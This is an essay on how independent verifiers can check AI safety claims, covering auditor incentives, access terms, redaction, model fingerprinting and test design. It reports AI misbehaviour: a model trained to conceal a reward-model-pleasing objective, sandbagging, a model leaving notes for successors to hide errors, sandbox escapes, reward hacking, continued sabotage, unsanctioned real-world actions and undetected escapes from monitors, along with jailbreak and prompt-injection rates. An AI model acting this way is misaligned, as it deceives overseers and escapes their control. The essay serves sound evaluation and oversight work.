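The state could also do the work itself, with its own weapons experts. To help it hire AI specialists too, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* suggests a federally funded research centre that could compete with industry for recruits and stay independent of commercial interests. The centre would not necessarily be independent of politicians, as the White House's informal supervision of CAISSI shows.

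Fathom, a nonprofit that has championed the IVO model, wants government to set one public standard and license private verifiers to compete at checking whether it is met. It supports the FRONTIER Act's provision for revoking the licence of a verifier whose work fails in the field. Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who helped to develop the IVO model, argues against simply giving CAISSI the money in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026). She says that nobody yet knows how much testing is enough to call an AI model safe, and that a competitive industry would draw investment and talent into finding out. Connecticut authorised a voluntary pilot in May, according to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*.

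Hadfield argues persuasively that many people need to try many methods. But competing verifiers give buyers what they want, and a developer choosing its own verifier may want a quick, cheap and favourable report. The best evidence on whether this happens comes from factories in India.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit yearly audits. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure its wastewater and chimney emissions. The safeguards looked strict, since no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years running and the regulator could strike off an auditor for a false report.

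Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. They took 473 plants, most of them textile factories, and randomly put about half under new rules for two years:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Plants under the old rules reported paying about 24,000, which was less than the measurements cost.
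3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the colleges' earned more.

Towards the end, the researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of plants audited under the old rules, to find out how honest those audits were.

| | Plant picks and pays | Random auditor, central pay |
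|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Auditors' dust readings just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' dust readings just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

"Just under" means between 75% and 100% of the legal limit. Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the dust limit, while the colleges found 59% above it. Given the audit prices, many auditors had probably not taken all the measurements.

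The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more violations at the plants the researchers had assigned them to, so the improvement did not come from attracting more honest people.

The factories also cut their pollution, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old rules, mostly in water. Part of this difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and it shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. The cuts came from the worst polluters, which the regulator was most likely to close or cut off from electricity, so honest audits seem to have changed behaviour where a factory had reason to fear the result.

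Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so their experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that it helped. But a reformer who copied only the cheapest part might achieve very little. For example, if plants could still pick their auditors, auditors known for leniency would still win business, even with some re-checking. The researchers also raised the money for the pool themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how plants would react to a levy.

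### What carries over to AI

The most transferable lesson is that the same auditor can behave differently depending on who chooses it, who pays it and who re-checks its work. Re-checking suits tests that another team can repeat. If the city's verifier runs 300 old claims through the agent, a second team could rerun 60 of them, chosen after the verifier has handed in its results, on the same version of the agent.

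Rechecking assessors' work and paying them for accuracy works badly for judgements. A pollution reading has a right answer, but an assessment of whether safeguards are adequate often doesn't, so paying for accuracy might only teach assessors to agree with the re-checker. A lenient evaluator of AI would probably also do something subtler than invent a number, such as choose a narrow question or soften a conclusion. Rerunning the tests won't reveal the questions the evaluator left out.

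More than 30 audit firms took part in Gujarat each year, and one visit took about a day. But only a handful of groups can assess a frontier AI developer, and each may need months to understand the company. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when an auditor needs a lot of time to learn a client's books. For AI, a clearinghouse might assign a verifier for two or three years and require either side to give public reasons for ending the arrangement early.

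### Whether losing a licence would deter leniency

Fathom proposes revoking the licences of lenient verifiers, but the threat deters them only if they expect to be caught. Gujarat's regulator could already strike off dishonest auditors, yet auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that being lenient with a developer earns a verifier an extra $1 million, and that its licence is worth $20 million in future profits. Leniency is profitable unless the chance of losing the licence is above 5%. If regulators act only after a catastrophe, and the chance of one is 1%, the expected penalty is $200,000 and leniency is still profitable. If a second team re-checks a fifth of all assessments and detects leniency half the time, the chance of being caught is 10%, and the expected penalty rises to $2 million.

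This assumes the regulator would revoke the licence. With only three licensed verifiers, revoking one licence would remove a third of the country's capacity, and officials might look for reasons not to. Fines or a year without new assignments would be easier to impose, so verifiers might take them more seriously.

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" to do the re-checking, modelled on the board that inspects the auditors of American public companies. It could ask a separate team, with the same access, to repeat an audit. A body like this would make Fathom's model much safer. It could also be combined with the clearinghouse, which would then give more work to verifiers whose findings held up when re-checked. Verifiers would compete to be accurate, and developers would have no say in which verifiers got more work.

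### How few verifiers there are

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that METR had between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo Research between 15 and 20. If Apollo is still that size, the six people it sent to OpenAI in November are about a third of its staff. METR's head, Elizabeth Barnes, says the main limit on its work is finding excellent researchers, which rapidly rising pay at AI companies makes harder (*ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*).

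The tests are becoming expensive too. A client asked EquiStamp, an evaluation company, to build a harder test of hacking ability. Chris Canal, who runs the company, told Axios that he would have to buy details of unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty such flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million before any model took the test.

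For frontier developers, this shortage looks manageable. A resident team of six at each of the six companies in the White House Accord would take 36 people from a field of a few hundred. That field is too small to serve the thousands of cities, banks and hospitals that use AI, but most of them need a statistician, a security tester and someone who knows the work, rather than METR. Universities and ordinary audit firms employ plenty of each. Brundage and colleagues would train academics as part-time auditors and accredit them by speciality, which seems the quickest way to serve customers like the city.

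### The complaint about shared backgrounds

Many frontier evaluators have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good and whose supporters often worry about human extinction from AI. Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that Trump administration officials distrusted evaluators for this reason, and that David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, called outside assessments "pseudoscience". They fear that evaluators will exaggerate the danger.

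Bak-Coleman has nearly the opposite fear. He writes that wealthy investors in AI companies also fund charities that fund evaluators, and that staff move among all three. He asks whether anyone would trust an oil-company inspector with similar connections. He doesn't identify a finding that an evaluator softened, and says his concern is the structure and whether the public can trust it.

Verifiers can have close connections to AI companies. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had finished. AI companies and safety officials also say that the field has always been small, and that people who have worked at frontier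 developers are well suited to testing their models.

That fairly explains why the ties exist, but it doesn't make them harmless. Barnes once wrote that METR was open to donations from some employees of AI companies, but it now refuses them. Its funders include Pew and the Packard Foundation as well as groups close to effective altruism. Other organisations are less diversified. Epoch AI's *Funders* shows that the research group received $22.7 million from a single philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving, in October 2026. Epoch deserves credit for disclosing this dependence, although disclosure doesn't reduce it.

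A tester's beliefs matter more in choosing what to measure than in measuring it. They don't make a measurement wrong, and a sceptic with the same access can repeat it. But people who fear extinction will tend to look for models that escape human control, and may never think to check for wrongful refusals. Whoever commissions an assessment can correct for this by setting some of the questions and including at least one person on the team who thinks the others are focused on the wrong risks.

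## Getting enough access to the system and the company

Suppose the nonprofit and the university group win the city's contract together. They ask the vendor for the agent's logs, a copy of the agent with its filters switched off, and an hour with the engineer who built the part that reads applicants' letters, but the vendor offers them only a login.

A login may be enough to check some of the city's safety claims and useless for others, so the city should decide which claims need more access before anyone signs. Brundage and colleagues similarly sort audits into four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the top level, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. In January 2026 they considered the first level the best existing practice and the top two not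 yet feasible. Anyone who commissions a check today should assume that a company determined to fool the verifier could probably do so.

### What each kind of access can settle

An ordinary user's login lets a verifier refute claims about the product but is poor for confirming them. If the verifier talks the agent into opening a stranger's file, the claim about permissions is false, and anyone else with a login can repeat the test. But if the attack fails, the verifier can't tell whether the model was incapable of opening the file or a filter happened to catch that wording. The vendor may also have recognised the test account and treated it with special care, which the city can easily prevent by opening the accounts itself under ordinary names.

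To find out what a model can do, the verifier needs a version without safeguards and, preferably, the right to train it further. The group that later became METR had only an early version of GPT-4 to test. According to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, the group wrote that to judge the model's risky abilities reliably, it would need to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning (extra training on chosen examples). Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that ordinary prompts don't bring out. However, testing a model without safeguards reveals little about the product in use, because customers get the version with safeguards.

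Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers often show customers only a summary. The raw text can reveal that the agent refused a claim because it misread a pay slip, or that it reached the right decision for a bad reason. In the pilot of early 2026, METR received raw reasoning from the internal models of all four companies. Logs show more because they cover what the model did outside tests. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* describes OpenAI's finding that, during training, its GPT-5.6 Sol model began leaving instructions that advised future versions to hide errors from users, which no customer could have seen.

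A model's written reasoning may leave out what drove its answer, and a log contains only what somebody set it to record. These records may also be far too long to read. The outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had to hand much of their analysis to AI agents, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

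A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves. A verifier who has them can study the activity inside the model and retrain it. The training data shows what the model learned from and what earned it a reward. Access to both the weights and the training data is best for checking claims about hidden tendencies, such as "nobody has trained this model to favour certain applicants", although a search that finds nothing doesn't prove that no such tendency exists. This access is also the hardest to get, because anyone who copies the weights has copied the product. A developer will usually insist that the work happens on its own premises.

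Evaluators need documents and access to staff to check claims about the company. For its 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR received existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. A year later it compared the public and private versions of another such report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. It also found, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, that the public report "overall understates" how much AI development was accelerating, which testing a model would not have shown.

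Conversations can reveal things that document requests would not, because the verifier has to know a document exists before asking for it. Sydney Von Arx told Boise State Public Radio that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. The city has an advantage here because it can give the verifier access to its own caseworkers, refusal letters and appeals records without anyone else's permission.

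### Looking for a hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, March 2025) reports an experiment on how much deep access helps. Researchers led by a team at Anthropic gave a model a bad objective and challenged other researchers to find it.

The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The documents described biases that reward models supposedly have, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of these biases. It also exploited others that appeared only in the documents, so it had apparently learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models, even at the user's expense. The researchers also trained it not to reveal this aim.

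Four teams had three days to investigate a model. They knew that something might be wrong with it, but not what. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found its hidden objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and did not find the objective.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants deep access, but there were only four teams. If one team was bound to fail, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the one with the least access. The fourth team lacked both the weights and the data, so its failure doesn't show which mattered. The training data also contained documents that plainly described the biases. A developer that gave its model a bad objective by accident would have no such documents for an auditor to find.

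Later experiments complicate the case for deep access. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) had an AI agent investigate the same model. It found the objective in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when the researchers pooled the findings of many agents working in parallel. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) then built *AuditBench*, a collection of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. Their AI investigator did best with tools that only sent prompts and read replies, although tools for looking inside the model sometimes helped. The investigator caught models trained on invented documents more easily than models trained on demonstrations of the bad behaviour. The 2025 experiment relied on invented documents, so its teams may have had a fairly easy target.

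Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested a different kind of concealment in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute. One team trained five models, some of which underperformed on purpose, and another team tried to identify those models but could not do so reliably, even with access to the models' internals. Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration brought out the concealed ability, but it sometimes improved the other models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been underperforming on purpose.

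These results suggest that verifiers should base their access requests on what they are checking. A verifier checking that a model can't do something dangerous should press hard for permission to fine-tune it. A verifier looking for odd behaviour may make good progress with a login, a large budget for prompts and an AI to write them.

### Outsiders inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. The two companies have since acted quite differently.

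Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first arrangement on October 15. The company argues that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, but that evaluators can see this material and tell the public what they conclude. Six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They still can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. The lack of customer data is probably the most serious omission, since it would show misuse by customers.

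METR has the best terms of any evaluator at Anthropic. The company is developing three tiers of access:

1. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report on these terms.
2. Those in the second see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public.
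3. METR, in the third, has similar publication rights to the second tier and employee-like access.

Readers of an outside review of Anthropic's work should therefore find out which tier the reviewer was in, because a favourable review is much weaker evidence if Anthropic had to approve its publication.

OpenAI announced its four evaluators a month later. Their tasks concern alignment (whether models act as their developers intend) and the safeguards meant to catch models when they don't.

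| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it will examine | What it may see | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, saved copies from partway through training, code, datasets and training results | thezvi, UA.News |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by scored attempts) | Saved copies, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | thezvi |
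| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models with raw reasoning, selected tests, past transcripts and safety case documents | Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* |
| Goodfire | Problems in training runs, using analysis of the models' internals | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Mother Jones |

Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. METR's task is narrower than the broad survey of misbehaviour it had proposed, and the scope of a second METR study, of OpenAI's monitoring, has not yet been agreed. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so its work is useful but closer to consultancy than to verification. thezvi points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. OpenAI told Boise State Public Radio that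 no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

METR may learn more from examining one training run thoroughly than from looking briefly at twenty, so a narrow scope is not necessarily a fault. It becomes a problem when the company can shrink the scope after the work begins, which Apollo says has already happened. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote in early December that OpenAI had interpreted the full assessment as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called that a mischaracterisation, and outsiders can't yet tell who is right. The scope matters because one of the four claims Apollo set out to test is that models have not tried to subvert their developers during internal use, and training records alone can't confirm that. According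 to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), researchers at Nightingale said the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

OpenAI must also approve the Transluce staff who come in, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. It chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

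The last rule makes some sense, because employees can be mistaken and a second source is good practice, but it means an employee can't report a problem privately. thezvi adds that OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. Whether or not the dismissals were fair, colleagues may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. That would be a better rule, and the evaluator would still be responsible for checking what it hears.

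A company that controls access also controls how much time investigators get. Mother Jones reports that the Hugging Face investigation Chris Painter described to Congress began with two days on site, and that two later invitations from OpenAI brought the total to six days. A company can limit what investigators find, without censoring them, by deciding whether they can come back.

One of Transluce's terms is worth copying into almost any contract. Transluce can request more access during its work, and although OpenAI decides whether to grant it, Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. The city's verifier could do the same with the vendor. The vendor would be more reluctant to withhold the logs for March, for example, if a public report would disclose the refusal.

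### Redaction and delay

On November 5, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This work was separate from the embedded arrangement and had begun before it. Over about 11 weeks, METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviewed researchers. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that help from AI accounted for much of the speedup.

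Readers can see few of the reasons for this. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, say that redactions had occurred, and list which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he justified them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up might give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that METR worries about.

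The second reason is serious, but both reasons would justify hiding the same facts, so an outsider can't tell how much was hidden for the public's benefit and how much for the company's. Anthropic was two weeks from selling shares to the public at the time. In its defence, it let METR publish conclusions that contradicted its own risk report, which a company bent on managing its image would have suppressed first.

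The usual remedy for redactions is to let somebody else read the full text. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This is better than giving them only to managers, but the committee is still part of OpenAI. The public will get less, because OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information and Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If Transluce found that the tests missed deception in such a model, the public would not be told.

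Anthropic has proposed a stronger rule for everybody. The framework it published in June, as quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, would have evaluators see the unredacted risk report and then say publicly whether the redactions were appropriate and whether they mattered. Evaluators would have to keep details such as a model's design, cost and size confidential, but could otherwise publish nearly anything, including complaints about how the company had treated them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) uses the term "meta-transparency" for the right to explain the limits of one's own work. Verifiers should insist on at least this right, because a report with unexplained gaps can mislead readers more than no report at all.

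The contract should set separate terms for delaying publication. OpenAI wants time to fix what assessors find before they publish it, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for "responsible disclosure periods". This is right for a security flaw. If the city's verifier finds wording that makes the agent approve any claim, publishing it before it is fixed would invite fraud. The same argument doesn't apply to a finding that the vendor misstated its error rate, since nobody can exploit that. Without a fixed limit, a vendor can use delay to block publication altogether. A contract could allow, say, 30 days for flaws that an attacker could use and only a week for correcting factual mistakes in everything else.

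Developers have reason to worry about leaks. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed the organisation's public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. An evaluator that holds secrets from several competing developers is an attractive target, which is a good argument for working on the developer's premises and machines. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. They also suggest having an AI summarise material that is too sensitive to share directly, but the auditor would have to trust the summary, and Greenblatt's experience with AI analysts gives reason to doubt it.

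### Proving that the tested model is the one in use

A verifier learns only about the copy of the model it examined, and outside testers have often examined an early one. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, the company has supported independent evaluations of early checkpoints (copies saved before a model is finished) since GPT-4. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that testers of its o3 model received both early checkpoints and the final candidates for launch. Giving testers the final candidates is a clear improvement, but the developer can still change the model the day after launch.

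The easiest safeguard is a good version record, which takes almost no effort to keep. For each decision, the log records the model's version, its settings, and the vendor's standing instructions to the agent. This reveals honest mistakes but not lies, because the vendor writes the log.

The verifier can also compare behaviour. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared answers from 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models with answers from the weights Meta had published. Eleven services gave measurably different answers. Some may simply have compressed the model to save money, but their customers were still not getting quite the model they thought they were.

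The weekly rerun of old claims applies the same idea to the benefits agent. Suppose an update changes the decision on 2% of claims, and that the agent otherwise always decides the same claim the same way. Rerunning 100 old claims would have an 87% chance of revealing the update. If the update affected only one claim in 10,000, even 300 reruns would almost certainly miss it. This method needs no cooperation from the developer, but it is bad at detecting rare changes, including a deliberate backdoor.

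A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, is a short code calculated from a file. Changing a single digit in the model's weights produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly construct another file with the same one. The calculation takes little computing power, even for a very large model. The verifier computes the fingerprint of the model it tests, and anyone who later sees the file can check that it matches. The fingerprint is safe to publish because it doesn't reveal the weights. But the developer could keep the approved file in one place and run a different one for customers. The filters, tools and standing instructions around the model also need fingerprints, because the fingerprint of the weights doesn't cover them and any of them can change how the agent treats a claim.

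Secure hardware closes part of this gap. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area, designed so that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter it. The chip takes a fingerprint of the software and model loaded there and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A verifier could run its tests there without seeing the model's weights or showing the developer its questions. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a prototype of this in *Attestable Audits*. If the same hardware then runs the city's agent, its signed statements can show that the agent is using the tested model.

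Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) found that the secure mode on Nvidia's H100 chips slowed most typical queries by under 7%. Trusting the hardware is the greater difficulty. In October 2025, researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD secure hardware and forge signed statements. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which the company being audited or its cloud provider often has.

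A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust the hardware. It is a mathematical proof that a computation was done correctly, and it does not reveal the secret inputs. The developer first publishes a code that commits it to one set of weights, then attaches a proof to each answer showing that those weights produced the answer. Anyone can check the proof without learning the weights.

These proofs take a lot of computing time. In *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024), proving one run of a model with 13 billion weights took up to 15 minutes. If each benefit claim needed one 15-minute proof, 300 test claims would take about three days on one machine, and a million claims would take more than 28 years. Faster methods and more machines would help, but frontier models are many times larger than the one in the paper. A developer could reduce the computing time by proving only a random sample of answers,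 as long as someone else picks the sample after the answers have gone out.

Even a perfect proof would show only that certain weights produced a certain answer. The weights could still be biased against pensioners, and the software around the model could send a letter that contradicts the answer. For a benefits agent, the money would be better spent on a version log, a weekly rerun of old claims, and a contract that fines the vendor for unannounced changes.

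## Testing the model itself

Once the verifier knows exactly which version of the agent it has, it can start testing. It needs separate kinds of test for what the underlying model can do, whether an attacker can get round the safeguards, and how the agent behaves when nobody is attacking it.

### Ability tests

The tester first writes down which ability is being tested and what result would show that the model has it. The tasks should range from easy ones to ones the model probably can't manage, and skilled people should attempt the same tasks so that their scores can be compared with the model's. The tester then switches off the safeguards and tries to get the model's best performance by using several styles of instruction and running each task more than once.

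According to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures a model's hacking ability roughly by the longest tasks it completes 80% of the time, where a task's length is the time a human expert would need. This "time horizon" is a rough guide because, as AISI points out, AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly, but easily completes others that people find hard.

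By May 2026 the institute's tasks had become too easy. *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded on nearly all of the longest tasks, which would take an expert up to 12 hours. Scores this high set only a lower bound on a model's ability.

AISI also runs "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model has to break into. Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company in 6 of 10 attempts, and an attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10. If the true success rate for the control system attack is 30% and attempts are independent, an attacker who tries ten times has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once.

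Comparing a test result with a threshold can be hard. For the biology tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, teams of experts used the model on research projects, and graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached its higher danger threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi agrees with the decision but asks what number would have changed it, a question that a verifier should ask before the test.

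A numerical threshold leaves room for argument too. One of Anthropic's thresholds is whether AI has doubled the pace of its research progress. thezvi cites an estimate of 1.88 times, with a 95% range from 1.62 to 2.28, and objects that nobody could confidently call that less than double. Anthropic at first judged itself below the threshold. The day after releasing the model, it said in its share-sale documents that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models. The rules should specify whether the best estimate or the top of the range has to be below the threshold.

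Verifiers should try to draw out a model's best performance when testing the claim that it can't do something dangerous, but not when testing a vendor's claim that an agent does its job well. If the verifier lets the benefits agent try each case ten times and keeps the best answer, the result will overstate the agent's usual performance. The verifier should instead use the agent's ordinary settings and give caseworkers the same files for comparison.

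### Safeguard tests

A safeguard test starts with a list of things the product should refuse to do. Experts then try to make the product do them with its safeguards on, both by hand and with automated attacks. Automated attacks are easy enough to rerun after every update, but people are better at inventing new ones.

The tester should report how much effort a successful attack took as well as how often attacks succeeded, because the success rate alone can miss an improvement. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a British government announcement from December 2025, states that every system AISI tested was still open to some kind of bypass. But the time its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way of getting round a model's safety rules, had risen from minutes to several hours between generations of models.

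Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) with its own attackers and offered outsiders rewards for finding flaws. *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 hours of testing produced no universal jailbreak. That is a good result, but Anthropic organised the test, and finding no universal jailbreak doesn't rule out narrower ones that work on one kind of request. How the hours were divided also matters, because one team with 1,000 hours can build on what it learns, whereas a hundred people who each spend ten hours will mostly try the same obvious things.

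Public contests produce much larger numbers. In spring 2025, AISI and the AI security company Gray Swan invited people to make 22 models misbehave in 44 specific ways. Gray Swan (2025) counted 1.8 million attempts and 62,000 successes, or about one in 29. That average covers strong and weak models and both expert and beginner attackers, so it doesn't give the odds for any particular attacker.

The company's Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched in December 2026, compares individual models. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that attacks hidden in prompts succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Nvidia's model did badly even though Nvidia had worked with Gray Swan on 12 of the tracker's 17 tests.

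A safeguard test also has to cover false alarms. Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing, and says the safeguards are equally robust. A verifier would have to test both parts of that claim, because a fall in blocks could mean fewer false alarms or more missed attacks.

For the city, an attacker's effort can be converted fairly directly into money. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker needs 40 hours to find wording that makes the agent approve a false claim, and values that time at $2,000. If the wording works only once and the claim pays $900, the fraud loses money, but if it works on every claim, the attacker is in profit by the third. The verifier should therefore try each successful attack on other claims before reporting how hard it was to find.

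### Behaviour tests

In a behaviour test, the verifier gives the agent a realistic task that includes a chance to cheat or exceed its permissions, and counts how often the agent does so without being told to. For the benefits agent, the verifier might create a claim with a missing bank statement and leave a caseworker's password in a shared folder. The agent should write to the applicant for the statement, but it could use the password to look in places it has no permission to enter.

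The tester has to define in advance what counts as misconduct. In a study of its hacking tests, AISI counted as cheating any action that went outside the scope of the task or that the rules explicitly prohibited.

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes Anthropic's test of its own models in a deliberately weakened sandbox. The test used more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Gray Swan's tracker uses 25 scenarios to test for "reward hacking", in which a model raises its score without doing the task. AISI tested whether models would continue sabotage already under way.

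The last result in the table comes from a test in which AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the test went wrong when the model took actions that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic describes the incident in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

| Who ran the test | What counted as bad behaviour | How often it happened |
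|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, on its own models | Using credentials or files from outside the sandbox | Mythos 5.2: 3.1%; Opus 5.5: 3.3%; Sonnet 5.5: 5.1%; Mythos 5.1: 21%; Mythos 5: 39% |
| Gray Swan, a private security company | Raising the score without doing the task | GPT-6.2 Astra: 0.8%; Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5: 4.1%; Grok 4.7: 50.9%; Gemini 3.8 Flash: 62.8% |
| AISI, a British state body | Actively continuing sabotage | Mythos Preview: 7%; Sonnet 4.6: 4%; Opus 4.6: 3%; Opus 4.7: never |
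| AISI | Unsanctioned actions outside the test | Mythos 5: 9 of 43 runs (21%) |

The fall from 39% to 3.1% is therefore a developer's measurement of its own product. AISI, METR and another outside tester, Frontier Design, also examined the underlying model before release, but that doesn't make Anthropic's figure independent. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own measures instead of validating the company's, and here Anthropic picked both the scenarios and the offence. AISI has no stake in the models it tests. Gray Swan didn't make the models it ranks either, but its independence also depends on which of the developers are its customers.

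The 3.1% also doesn't measure how often Mythos 5.2 breaks rules in ordinary use, where cheating is rarely the only way to finish a job. It is more useful for comparing models. The difference between 3.1% and 3.3% is about four of the 1,800 scenarios, which could easily be chance. The difference between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 is more than 600 scenarios, so the model's behaviour in this test did change.

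Another figure for the same model seems to contradict this one, but it comes from a test of ability, while Anthropic was measuring inclination. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at AISI (2026), examines how easily overseers can catch a misbehaving model. AISI told the model to try to escape. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest sandbox without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out. That figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused. Counting those, it escaped undetected in about 16% of runs.

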